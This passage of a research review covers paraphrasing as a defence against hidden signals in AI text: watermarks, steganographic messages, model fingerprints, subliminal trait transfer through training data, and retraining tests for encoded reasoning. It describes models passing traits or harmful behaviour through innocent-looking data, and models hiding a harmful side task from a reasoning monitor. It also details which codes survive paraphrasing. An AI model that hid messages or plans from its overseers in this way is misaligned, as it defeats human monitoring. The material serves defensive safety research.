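| SemStamp | 49.8% | 39.8% | 28.6% | 17.2% |
| k-SemStamp | 61.7% | 43.1% | 22.5% | 15.5% |
| PMark | 51.5% | 57.5% | 40.0% | 48.9% |
| SAMark | 90.5% | 88.1% | 78.6% | 76.8% |

After a plain rewrite by GPT-4.1-mini, the red-green watermark was easier to detect than any of the three older meaning-based ones. The rewrite apparently kept enough of the wording for a word-based detector to work, but disrupted the meaning-based watermarks by changing sentence boundaries and order. A watermark carried by sentence meaning can therefore be more fragile than one carried by word choice if it also depends on sentence boundaries and order.

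The instruction to use new words cut red-green detection by about half or more, but it lowered SAMark's detection rate by only about two percentage points. With a second model, SAMark's detection rates after whole-passage rewriting were between 73% and 93%. No test included both SAMark and AliMark, and their developers used different paraphrasers, so it is unclear which would survive paraphrasing better under the same conditions.

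Keeping a whole text on the same two sides pushes the model to repeat itself. With SAMark's repetition filters off, 7.7% of sentences were duplicates and 29% of four-word sequences were repeats. The filters reduced these figures to 0.3% and 5%. Ordinary text about a single subject may also lean to one side, so setting a reliable threshold requires real unmarked texts as well as the scoring formula.

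### The price of surviving a paraphrase

All of these watermarks need the model to write far more text than it keeps. In a comparison by Huo and colleagues, the model wrote about 65 tokens for every token of finished text with SemStamp or k-SemStamp, 50 with PMark and 47 with SAMark. A red-green watermark needs only one. PMark's full detector also had the model write more than 1,000 tokens for each sentence it checked.

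Using fewer candidates weakens the signal. With 64 candidates per sentence and a 5% false positive rate, AliMark detected the watermark in 66.6% of book summaries after GPT-3.5 had rewritten each one as a whole. Detection fell to 29.6% with eight candidates. Without software to discard the other drafts, a model would have to write each sentence in the right region directly, and these experiments do not test whether it can.

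Capacity is limited for a similar reason. Choosing one of 64 candidates can convey at most 6 bits. The sentences in these tests averaged about 23 tokens, so the limit is roughly a quarter of a bit per token before any allowance for errors. Doubling the number of candidates adds only one bit per sentence.

Meaning-based watermarks are also harder to detect after some kinds of damage that word-based ones withstand. When Huo and colleagues randomly deleted 30% of the words in book summaries, they still detected the word-based red-green watermark in 99.0% of the summaries, at a 1% false positive rate. The detection rate was 82.9% for the full version of PMark, 63.4% for SemStamp and 19.2% for k-SemStamp. Missing words can distort a sentence's meaning, and a text has only a few sentences to count. A faithful paraphraser would not cause this kind of damage, but careless editing might.

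### From a watermark to a message

The watermarks above carry no message, but Xiong, Lu and colleagues sent whole messages by combining sentence meaning with an error-correcting code (*Robust Coverless Linguistic Steganography via Sentence Embedding Space with Global Resynchronization*, 2026). After Parrot paraphrased the text, only 0.38% of the message bits were wrong. Of the six older methods compared, four did little or no better than guessing, and the most robust had an effective error rate of 21%.

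The payload was about 0.13 bits per token in short conversational sentences and 0.07–0.08 in longer ones. Some older methods could embed 1 to 2.5 bits per token but could not recover them after a paraphrase. At about four bytes per token, the new method carries roughly 18 to 33 bits per kilobyte, at least six times the limit of 3 bits per kilobyte that Roger and Greenblatt reported for their schemes.

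However, the sender in this study had much more freedom than a model answering a question. The sentences had to look natural, but did not have to solve a problem or support a conclusion. Such a requirement would leave fewer meanings to choose from, and so less room for a message. Xiong and colleagues also did not test what happens when a rewriter merges, splits or reorders the sentences.

In experiments aimed at increasing the payload, halving the redundancy in the error-correcting code almost doubled the number of bits per token, from 0.13 to 0.26, but left less protection against mistakes. Trying to distinguish twice as many meanings at each step hardly changed the payload and raised the error rate after paraphrasing from 0.4% to 32%.

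## Unplanned signals in model fingerprints and training data

Researchers designed the watermarks and hidden messages in the experiments so far, but language models also leave unplanned patterns in their text. Some of these patterns survive paraphrasing, translation and even summarising. A paraphraser is a language model too, so it can add its own patterns to a text that had no hidden signal.

### Telling models apart

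Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected answers to the same prompts from five chat models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on another 1,000 from each. It identified the correct model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

Part of this fingerprint is easy to see. GPT-4o often wrote "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often wrote "according to" and "based on". Claude also used "the", "and" and "of" much less than the other models did, which is a signal that accumulates over the whole text. The first token of an answer, a local signal, was enough to identify the model with about 50% accuracy.

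Sun and colleagues altered the texts in several ways and trained a new classifier on each version to find where the rest of the fingerprint lies.

| Version of the text | What it keeps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Everything | 97.1% |
| Words in random order | Word frequencies | 88.9% |
| Letters in random order | Letter frequencies | 39.1% |
| Formatting only | Headings, lists, bold type and similar features | 73.1% |
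| Paraphrase | Meaning, and any wording or layout the rewriter copied | 91.4% |
| Translation into Chinese | Meaning, and any layout the translator copied | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summary | Main points | 58.1% |

Shuffling the words lowers accuracy by only about 8 points, so much of the signal lies in which words a model uses. Yet accuracy stays above 90% after a paraphrase, which changes many of those words, and after a translation into Chinese, which changes nearly all of them. Sun and colleagues therefore conclude that part of the fingerprint is in the meaning. GPT-4o tended to add background and detail, while Claude kept to the essential points. Habits like these affect which points an answer includes, so they produce a sequence-level signal.

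Translation does not completely isolate the meaning, because a translator may keep the headings, lists and paragraph breaks, and formatting alone identified the model 73.1% of the time. Summarising is a better test because it reduces every answer to one paragraph and drops most of the detail. Accuracy on the summaries was much lower, at 58.1%, but still almost three times what guessing would score.

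Training a new classifier for each version also made identification easier. Unlike a watermark detector, which applies a fixed rule, these classifiers could learn how each model's patterns look after rewriting. A reader would need thousands of labelled examples from the same paraphraser to train such a classifier.

Roger and Greenblatt's formula can convert these results into bits by treating the five models as five equally likely messages, which gives a maximum of 2.3 bits. The original texts carry at least 2.1 bits of information about which model wrote them, the paraphrases 1.7 and the summaries 0.5. Paraphrasing therefore preserves roughly four-fifths of this information.

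But every answer from the same model carries the same bits, so a second answer from Claude shows only that Claude wrote that one too. Somebody who could choose which of the five models answered each question could spell out a message through those choices. A model answering in its usual style makes no such choice, so its fingerprint identifies which model wrote the text but cannot carry a message that the model has chosen.

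### What a paraphraser leaves in place

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) separated layout from wording more carefully. The researchers asked eight models from different families, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, the same 799 mostly open-ended questions. Random guessing would identify the right model 12.5% of the time.

They measured four kinds of evidence: length and layout, grammar and vocabulary habits, exact words and strings of letters, and an embedding (the numbers an encoder uses to represent the text's meaning). They also cut the opening and closing words of the texts and removed formatting, capital letters, punctuation and emojis.

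| Version of the text | Layout | Grammar and vocabulary | Exact words | Embedding | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4% | 60.7% | 80.1% | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| Stripped | 25.6% | 49.6% | 67.8% | 50.9% | 67.0% |
| Full paraphrase | 48.1% | 53.3% | 68.2% | 57.8% | 71.9% |
| Full paraphrase, then stripped | 23.1% | 41.8% | 53.9% | 41.9% | 55.9% |

The paraphraser hardly affected the layout evidence, which suggests that it copied most of the layout. This supports the suspicion that some of the fingerprint in Sun and colleagues' paraphrases was not in the meaning. Stripping removed much more of the layout evidence, and stripping and paraphrasing together lowered overall accuracy to 55.9%.

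Even after paraphrasing, exact words were the best single clue to which model wrote a text. The paraphraser may have reused some of the original words, but content also affects vocabulary. If one model illustrates inflation with the price of bread and another with rent, a faithful paraphrase will keep "bread" or "rent". A classifier that counts words can therefore detect the choice of example.

A comparison across languages avoids this problem. Modarres and colleagues trained a classifier on embeddings of models' English answers and tested it on the same models' Chinese answers. It identified the right model 40.2% of the time. The classifier could not have relied on English phrases, so some habits of content or organisation must carry over between languages.

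The fingerprint is also easier to detect in longer text. From 50 words of paraphrased and stripped text, the classifier identified the model about 22% of the time if the words came from the beginning or middle of the answer, and 27% if they came from the end. From the whole answer, it identified the model about 50% of the time.

The classifier's accuracy also depends heavily on the task. In unaltered text, it identified 95.3% of arguments and pieces of advice, but only 39.4% of answers that combined given sources and 35.9% of those that rewrote a given text. When the prompt supplies the content, a model makes fewer choices that could reveal its habits. A paraphraser works under the same constraint, so its fingerprint should be fairly weak. But 35.9% is nearly three times the rate expected from guessing, so rewriting a text can leave traces of the rewriter.

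### Habits that pass through training data

These traces matter more if somebody trains another model on the text. Sun and colleagues trained two copies of the same Qwen model, one on answers from Llama and the other on answers from Gemma. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. Each copy had learned recognisable patterns from the model that wrote its training text.

A model can also pick up traits from training text that does not appear to express them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) called this *subliminal learning*. They had a "teacher" model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student began to prefer owls too. The effect occurred only when the teacher and student came from the same base model, and so had started with the same internal weights. The same process could also pass on harmful behaviour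 through innocent-looking data.

Shared weights help because each weight affects many outputs. When a student adjusts its weights to copy the teacher's numbers, its answers to questions about animals can also change. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) analysed a simple case mathematically in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. Their teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits, while the student learned only to match some of the teacher's unrelated outputs on random noise.

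Suppose that teacher and student start with identical weights and each take one small training step. Write *g* for the direction in which the teacher's digit scores had to change to reduce its errors. The student's digit scores then change by approximately

c M Mᵀ g

where c is a positive constant and the matrix M describes how the two kinds of output depend on the shared weights. The part of this change that lies along *g* is proportional to gᵀMMᵀg, which equals |Mᵀg|² and so can never be negative. The student's scores therefore move in the teacher's direction or not at all, even though the student never sees a digit. Li and colleagues confirmed their predictions on small image classifiers, so their work makes the effect in language models less mysterious but does not prove that it happens in the same way.

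### A paraphraser can add a signal

A paraphraser seems less likely than a writer of random numbers to pass on a trait, because it has to preserve somebody else's meaning. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested whether it can do so anyway. They used GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student, in the following steps:

1. They collected 1,000 neutral sentences that had nothing to do with animals, such as one about how microscopes magnify small objects.
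2. They instructed the teacher to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase each sentence 15 or 16 times while preserving the meaning.
3. A second model scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and they discarded any that scored 0.95 or less. They also removed paraphrases containing words related to the animal.
4. They trained the student on 10,000 pairs, each consisting of a request to paraphrase a sentence and the teacher's reply.
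5. They asked the student 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each.

A comparison student was trained on paraphrases that the same model wrote without being told to love an animal. The student whose teacher was told to love dolphins named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the comparison student did. For eagles, the difference was 11.1 points.

The other three animals gave much weaker results. The differences were 3.6 points for owls, 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves. The difference for owls varied so much between questions that it was not statistically significant. The result for wolves is doubtful too, because its p-value was 0.026 and a common correction for five tests would require a value below 0.01.

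Gisler and colleagues then replaced the neutral sentences with hostile ones, such as one calling dolphins vicious bullies. The teacher paraphrased these faithfully, yet its student still named dolphins 18.1 points more often than the comparison student did. The figure for eagles was 12.8 points. Neutral paraphrases of the same hostile sentences produced no significant increase, so frequent mentions of the animal do not explain the change.

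The fidelity filter may have missed subtle differences in meaning. A second automated judge rejected about 2% of the neutral paraphrases that the first had accepted, and no human raters checked the paraphrases. The teacher was also instructed to imbue its answers with love for the animal. Nobody would give a trusted paraphraser that instruction, but a paraphraser could acquire an unwanted trait in its own training, and its developers might not know about it.

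Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, using a different model, Llama 3.1, and a preference for tigers. Their teacher model paraphrased a standard collection of instructions and answers, and they filtered the paraphrases more strictly because ordinary language can easily hint at a trait.

A paraphraser could erase the writer's hidden signal completely and still leave one of its own, which is a different problem from the writer's signal surviving. The data-processing inequality limits what the rewritten text can reveal about the writer's hidden message, but not what it can reveal about the paraphraser.

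The risk arises when developers train a model on the rewritten text, so it matters where the paraphraser came from. Roger and Greenblatt wanted a paraphraser weaker than the model that wrote the text, but a weak model can still have unwanted traits. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each piece of training data and testing that model directly for such traits.

Using a paraphraser from a different base model should reduce the risk. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested many pairs of small models using number sequences. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, the student's preference for the chosen animal rose above that of every comparison student in 97% of runs, by a median of 35.3 points. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, this happened in 14% of runs, by a median of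 2.5 points. This transfer was weak, but more frequent than chance would explain.

Paraphrasing training data with an unrelated model does not always remove hidden signals. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting the data with a different model failed to remove some trained-in preferences.

### One direction inside the model

Researchers have proposed several explanations for how meaningless numbers or faithful paraphrases can carry a preference. Blank and colleagues trace the effect to a single *steering vector*. A language model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that someone adds to these activations to change the model's behaviour in a particular way.

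Blank and colleagues calculated the vector for a preference for cats by comparing a model's average activations with and without an instruction to love cats. They then tested whether this vector was responsible for passing on the preference through the teacher's number sequences. The sequences still passed it on when the team replaced the instruction with the vector alone, but the effect almost disappeared when they kept the instruction and removed the vector.

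The student developed a similar vector during training. Adding it to an untrained copy made the copy choose cats more often. Undoing the change along that vector removed more than half of the student's new preference. Similar tests on the paraphrased data also pointed to a single vector.

This account could explain why some traits transfer and others do not. Across 16 animals, the effect of adding the vector directly to a model predicted well whether a student would acquire the preference. The preference did not transfer for the four animals where the vector had no effect.

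But Tang and colleagues found that the strength of the teacher's preference accounted for most of this relationship in their models. After allowing for that, they could no longer detect a link between the vector's effect and the amount of transfer. Blank and colleagues do not claim that the vector explains everything, since removing it left part of the student's preference in place.

The effect may also depend on how and where developers look for it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) examines students trained with LoRA, a method that adds a small set of new weights to a model and leaves the original ones unchanged. In one set of tests, the added weights produced most of the effect when active only at the word "Qwen" in the model's standard instructions, and very little when active everywhere except at that word. The preference was therefore closely tied to the training context.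 LoRA cannot be the whole cause, because Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when they trained all of a model's weights.

### A faint trace in everything the teacher writes

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, look for the trait in how training changes the student's weights. They assume that a teacher leaves much the same faint trace in its output on every task. The signal would then be broadly distributed, because every dataset the teacher produces contains it, and low-dimensional, because it pushes the student's weights in one consistent direction.

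To find that direction, they had one teacher produce datasets for several tasks and trained a separate student on each. Suppose three students' weights move by 7, 1 and 1 units in a direction connected with coding skill, and by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 units in a direction connected with owls. The average change is 3 units for coding and 1 for owls, so averaging alone would mostly reveal the coding skill.

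Egan and colleagues' method in effect divides each average by its variance, a measure of how much the students differ. The variance is 8 for coding and about 0.0067 for owls, so the result is 0.375 for coding and 150 for owls. The consistent direction now stands out, and finding it didn't require knowing in advance that the trait involved owls.

In tests on seven new tasks, the method recovered the animal preferences without prior information about which animals to look for. Exaggerating the direction it found made the student start mentioning the animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing that direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. This is good evidence that datasets on different subjects can carry the same trait in a similar way. But the method would miss a trait that affected some tasks much more than others.

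A signal present in every dataset may still be concentrated in a few places within each text. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues on "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. Most of the transfer disappeared when the student's training ignored those positions.

Later work supports this finding. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026), filtering out divergence tokens reduced transfer more than the other methods did for most of the animals and models tested. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compares how likely each token is with and without the teacher's bias. On average, five tokens accounted for 67% of the total difference in sequences from an owl-loving teacher and 71% in sequences from a teacher with malicious tendencies.

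The important positions differ from text to text, so the signal is not local in the way an agreed code word is. Finding these positions requires versions of the teacher with other traits, which a defender who doesn't know what trait to look for would not have.

Tang and colleagues found that a simpler accumulated signal, the frequency of each number, explains much of the transfer in Pythia models but little of it in OLMo models. They counted how often a biased teacher began its sequences with each number, then generated new sequences by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. The new sequences produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models.

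Ordinary paraphrasing would not remove such a signal from numerical data, because a faithful paraphraser has to keep the numbers. In prose, the paraphraser could replace many of the words that carry the bias, but it might introduce a bias of its own.

### A preference needs thousands of examples

Someone reading the training data is unlikely to notice a trait spread across it in this way, but methods that analyse the whole dataset may find it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for a written instruction that would best explain a teacher's output. In the standard experiments, the instructions they recovered reliably named the teacher's trait. The method sometimes found a trait that the student had not acquired. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that a model's average activations on the data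 gave no sign of the trait, but the changes the data would make to the model's weights showed some promise for detecting it.

These methods can detect a signal, but they do not remove it from the text. Both the methods and the student need a large collection of text from the same teacher. Gisler and colleagues used 10,000 paraphrases to change how often a student named one animal. The teacher did not choose a new message for each paraphrase, and nobody tried to read one from a single text. Subliminal learning therefore shows that a weak bias can add up during training, but it does not show that a model can send a chosen message in one answer.

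In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model a known steering vector and measured how closely a student model recovered it from number sequences. When the student had the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, it recovered the vector almost perfectly from a few hundred sequences. Recovery was much poorer when the student had only the tokens the teacher wrote, even with tens of thousands of sequences.

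If a teacher's bias raises the probability of "7" from 10% to 11%, a student that sees the probabilities can detect the change at once. A student that sees only the text must infer it from how often "7" appears, which varies by chance, so it needs many examples, as watermark detection does. Training for longer on the same text does not solve this, because the student eventually starts to learn the random quirks of that sample. New text from the same teacher does help, even if the prompts are the same, because the quirks change each time but the bias stays the same.

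## Using paraphrase to test reasoning models for hidden content

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether models' answers depend on the exact wording of their reasoning. They had a separate model reword the beginning of a chain of thought, then had the original model continue from there and give its answer. They found that the exact wording made little difference to the answers.

Developers have more reason to check newer reasoning models for hidden content, because these models learn largely by reinforcement learning. A model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct answers, whether or not a person can follow it.

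Interrupting a reasoning model to paraphrase its text can cause problems of its own. In exploratory trials with Claude, Fabien Roger, who co-wrote the 2023 study that counted surviving bits, found that asking the model to split its thoughts into labelled blocks, without any paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, by 7%. If accuracy falls after paraphrasing, the model may only be reacting to unfamiliar-looking text.

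### Training models on reworded reasoning

In 2025, Roger avoided this problem by training a model to reason in the reworded style from the start. The test had four steps:

1. Roger collected 10,000 correct chains of thought on mathematics problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased them.
3. Roger trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, the version that had not yet learned to reason at length, on the original texts and another copy on the paraphrases.
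4. Each copy then solved MATH problems by itself, writing its own reasoning from beginning to end.

If the wording of the original reasoning contained a useful code, the copy trained on the originals could learn it, but the copy trained on paraphrases could not, as long as the paraphraser had destroyed the code. The two copies scored almost the same, which suggested that encoded reasoning played no significant role.

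Roger also found that paraphrasing made little difference to the scores of four weaker base models, which were much lower overall. Scores were slightly worse when the paraphraser worked on the reasoning in separate pieces. That comparison was not exact, because Roger had not removed the paraphrases much longer or shorter than the originals.

Other trials showed that the reasoning text mattered. Models trained to answer with no reasoning, or after counting from 1 to 3,000, did poorly. Deleting 5% of the words from the training texts lowered scores slightly, and deleting 20% lowered them much more. Deletion lowered scores about as much for the paraphrases as for the originals, so damaged training text alone can make a model do worse.

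Roger also estimated how much encoded reasoning the test could have missed. The scores differed by about 1.4 percentage points. From reading the paraphrases, Roger thought the rewording must have broken at least a fifth of any link between wording and answers. If breaking at least a fifth of a code lowered the score by 1.4 points, the whole code could add at most about 7 points, compared with more than 50 for reasoning as a whole.

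This limit is rough. Each score has a standard error of about 1 point, so the true difference could plausibly be up to three times as large, and the limit would grow with it. The calculation also assumes that damaging a fifth of a code removes a fifth of its value. But a code with enough repetition could lose a fifth of its symbols and still deliver the whole message, in which case the two copies would score the same however much they relied on the code.

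Roger acknowledged that a paraphraser might change the wording too little, or change it in a way that a model could reverse. If it always replaced "big" with "huge" and "large" with "sizeable", a reader who knew only the old code couldn't decode the text, but a copy of the model trained on the paraphrases could learn the new pair of words. Roger gave the paraphraser rules for a standard style and had it choose its wording partly at random to make this less likely. Encoded reasoning might also have helped the original model while it was learning, even if a later copy could do well without it.

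None of these precautions affects a signal in the meaning. Roger worried more about this "semantic encoded reasoning" than about the kind hidden in wording, because paraphrasing would not remove it, but he guessed that the models of the time had equally little of both.

### Anthropic's checks on newer models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes a repeat of the experiment. The company took 11,000 mathematics transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning and had Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrase the reasoning. It also revised the instructions so that the paraphraser would copy large chunks of the original less often than Roger's had. The two retrained copies got very similar scores on AIME 2025, an American school mathematics contest, with 16 attempts at each question.

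Anthropic concluded from this that any information the paraphraser removed had not contributed much to the model's performance, which follows directly from the result. It also concluded that most of the information the model uses in its reasoning on mathematics is probably understandable to people. This second conclusion also requires assuming that the paraphraser would have removed most of what people could not understand.

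The test was also quite small. The contest has 30 questions, so a difference of 5 percentage points, which Roger said would be very concerning in a new model, amounts to one and a half questions. Sampling sixteen attempts at each question reduces the effect of luck on individual answers but does not make the questions more varied.

Because the test was expensive, Anthropic ran it on an earlier version of Opus 4.6 instead of the final one. It expected the result to hold for the final model, because most of the reinforcement learning was already complete and encoded reasoning would probably emerge gradually. Anthropic had also tried not to reward or penalise the model for the content of its reasoning during reinforcement learning. Because of an error, it did so in fewer than one in 10,000 training episodes.

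In a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the same model, Anthropic argues that mathematics is a good test because, of the subjects the model trained on heavily, it should be among those that benefit most from encoded reasoning. If the model does not use encoded reasoning there, it probably does not use it elsewhere. But mathematics leaves a writer fewer free choices of content than most subjects, so other kinds of text might be able to carry more of a signal in their meaning.

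Anthropic also describes a form of computation that the test cannot detect. Opus 4.6 answers some questions slightly better if it first reads a meaningless sequence such as "1 2 3", which gives it more computing steps but no information. A paraphrase of about the same length would provide the same benefit. However, the model can do little except parallel calculations this way. It cannot write down one result and build on it, so the risk is much lower than from a working secret code.

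The company repeated the test on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, again using reasoning from an earlier version of the model. It refers to "the likely absence of encoded reasoning content" but warns that the model may still leave out information a monitor would want. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, also has a section on ruling out encoded reasoning.

A model may leave its plan out of its written reasoning entirely, in which case there is no hidden code for paraphrasing to break. In one set of tests, Anthropic told its models to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. It reports that Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, while Opus 4.6 did so only 26% of the time. It also reports that Mythos Preview kept the side task out of its reasoning more successfully than Opus 4.6 at high thinking budgets.

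Later models may be harder to test. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5's reasoning is "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models. A paraphraser that cannot follow dense reasoning is more likely to lose a step that matters. Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, is among Anthropic's best models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which the company takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

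### When the signal survives the test

Anwar and colleagues' objections to paraphrase tests also apply to retraining. Both copies will score equally well if they learn a code that survived the paraphraser, or if neither learns it from a limited number of examples.

| What the original text contains | What happens in the test | Scores after retraining | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden signal | The paraphraser keeps the useful reasoning | Equal | Correct |
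| No hidden signal | The paraphraser damages the useful reasoning | Lower with paraphrases | False alarm |
| A useful hidden signal | The paraphraser destroys it | Lower with paraphrases | Correct |
| A useful hidden signal | The paraphraser preserves it | Equal | Missed |
| A useful hidden signal | Neither copy learns to use it | Equal | Missed |

Anwar and colleagues built six codes of their own to find out how often a code survives paraphrasing, and divided them into three types. Structural signals are in the formatting and are usually local. Syntactic signals are in the wording, and can be local or accumulated depending on how many choices carry them. Semantic signals are in the meaning, which makes them sequence-level.

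This classification does not distinguish a code in a single word from a slight bias across a thousand words. Each of the six codes used one feature consistently throughout the text, so none was a slight bias. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about accumulated signals.

The researchers trained a model to write summaries of imaginary loan applications and, in a separate step, to decide from a summary whether to approve the loan. The correct decision always depended on the applicant's nationality, which the summaries did not state. Someone using only the financial details could get about 70% of the decisions right. When the summaries signalled nationality through any of the six codes, the model got every decision right.

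They then paraphrased 1,000 summaries for each code, using two sets of instructions. The light instructions, adapted from Roger's, were to standardise the style and keep every detail. The aggressive instructions were to disrupt every possible hiding place while preserving the meaning. The table shows how many decisions the model then got right.

| Where the signal was | No paraphrase | Light paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
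|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, first code | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting, second code | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Choice of words | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Grammar | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Meaning, first code | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Meaning, second code | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The codes in the meaning survived both paraphrasers almost perfectly, as expected from theory and the sentence-level watermarks. The light paraphraser also left three of the four simpler codes mostly readable. Depending on the code, 46–74% of the pairs of neighbouring words in its output also appeared in the original, so it often rearranged phrases instead of replacing them.

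The results for the aggressive paraphraser may overstate how much it removed. After it rewrote the word-choice code, the model got only 38% of decisions right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Reversing every decision would have made 62% of them right, so the paraphrases still contained information about the correct answer. The model could not use this information because it had learned to read only the original code. In Roger's test, a copy of the model trains on the paraphrases, so it might learn how the altered signal works.

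Some of these findings apply only indirectly to Anthropic's tests. Anwar and colleagues did not train new models on their paraphrases, so they showed that the codes were still there but not that another model would learn them. Their paraphraser was a Qwen model, and its light instructions came from Roger's original experiment, which Anthropic later revised for Opus 4.6. They also point out that codes that emerge during reinforcement learning may be messier and easier to destroy than the ones they taught their model.

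### When rewriting damages ordinary reasoning

A developer worried about missing a code could use a more aggressive paraphraser, but this makes false alarms more likely. Anwar and colleagues had a model compare 600 summaries with their paraphrases. The light paraphraser preserved the content in 97% of cases and the aggressive one in 84%. For the word-choice code, the figure was 76%.

Some of the errors were serious. In one summary, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount, making them 12 times as high. In another, 12 years became "a decade and a half". The paraphraser also replaced exact figures with vague descriptions and added claims that were not in the original.

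To measure the effect of such errors alone, Anwar and colleagues paraphrased 2,000 summaries that contained no code. Overall accuracy fell from 69% to 66%. The share of loans correctly rejected fell further, from 67% to 59%, while the share correctly approved rose from 71% to 74%. The paraphraser had dropped some details that counted against applicants, such as high expenses. A tester who looked only at rejections would have seen a fall of 8 points and might have wrongly blamed a hidden signal.

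Errors like these could do more harm in a chain of thought, where each step may depend on the previous one. In one of Roger's examples, the model reaches a correct answer and decides to check it, but in the paraphrased version it calls the answer wrong before checking. Training on many such changes could teach a model to abandon correct results. Roger's scores barely fell, so these changes did little damage overall, but the example shows that a paraphraser can change the reasoning without changing any of the numbers.

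If the copy trained on paraphrases scores just as well, the paraphraser probably did not damage much useful reasoning, which gives some reassurance about false alarms. However, equal scores do not rule out codes in the meaning.

### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues instead propose using a chosen task to measure the steganographic gap between two readers, the receiver and the sentinel. The receiver may know the code, and for a chain of thought it is the model that wrote it. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability.

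The calculation uses each reader's best achievable score with and without the text:

gain = score with the text − score without the text

gap = receiver's gain − sentinel's gain

normalised gap = gap / receiver's gain = 1 − (sentinel's gain / receiver's gain)

Suppose both readers answer 50% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly without the text. With the text, the receiver answers 90% correctly and the sentinel 60%. Their gains are 40 and 10 points, so the gap is 30 points. The normalised gap is 30/40, or 0.75, which means the sentinel misses three-quarters of the benefit the receiver gets. If both readers scored 90% with the text, the gap would be zero, even if the text used unusual vocabulary.

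Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on a simple task, tracking whether a coin shows heads or tails through a series of flips. They trained one model to reason in private code words, a second to use only some of those words, and a third to reason normally. With the first model as receiver and the third as sentinel, the normalised gap was 0.92. Access to the text raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 points, which implies that the sentinel gained only about 4.

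When the second model was the sentinel, the gap fell to 0.29 because that model had some of the code words and gained 37 points. With two identical models, the gap was about zero, as expected. The gap did not depend only on how many code words the sentinel lacked, since it was 0.70 in another pairing where the sentinel also lacked two.

The measure also detected all six loan codes, including the two hidden in the meaning. The receiver scored 27 to 52 points higher than a sentinel trained on ordinary summaries. The comparison requires no rewriting, so it cannot miss a signal just because a paraphraser failed to remove it.

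Developers can also use the steganographic gap to check a paraphraser. Aggressive paraphrasing reduced the gap for the two formatting codes from 52 and 34 points to 13 and 8. For the codes in the meaning, the gap went from 48 and 28 points to 42 and 30, so the paraphraser hardly affected them. The gap can also serve as a training target for a paraphraser.

### Choosing the reader and the task

The gap is a reliable measure only if the sentinel is reliable. In one of the formatting tests, the sentinel got 48% of decisions right, although it could see all the financial details. The encoded summaries were longer and more cautious than the ones it had trained on, and it approved almost everything. When Anwar and colleagues had it first rewrite each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65%. About 17 points of the original 52-point gap therefore came from the unfamiliar style rather than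 the code.

A weak sentinel can also make the gap too small. In a test with progressively scrambled reasoning, a 3-billion-parameter sentinel sometimes gained more from lightly scrambled text than the 14-billion-parameter receiver gained from the clear version, which made the gap negative. The sentinel had more room to improve because it started from a lower baseline.

The most capable sentinel is not always the best at reading a code. Anwar and colleagues taught a version of GPT-4.1 to write reasoning in a cipher and tried several sentinels. Ordinary GPT-4.1 models understood more of it than GPT-5 models did, perhaps because they were more closely related to the model that wrote it. This makes choosing a sentinel harder, because a close relative of the suspect model may understand its code and so hide the gap, while an unrelated model may struggle with reasoning that is difficult but not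 coded. A company testing its most capable model may also have no trusted model of equal ability.

Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several sentinels. If a gap remains with more capable sentinels, hidden information is a better explanation than a difference in ability. Giving a sentinel more time to reason can also help. In the coin problem, sentinels that reasoned for longer worked out the code words more often, and the gap narrowed.

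The choice of task matters just as much. When Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words in mathematics reasoning but left the numbers alone, the gap for solving the problems stayed near zero, because the sentinel could still use the numbers. But the gap rose sharply when the task was to find remarks about being in a test, which the researchers had inserted into some of the texts. A developer who checked only the mathematical answers would have concluded that nothing was hidden.

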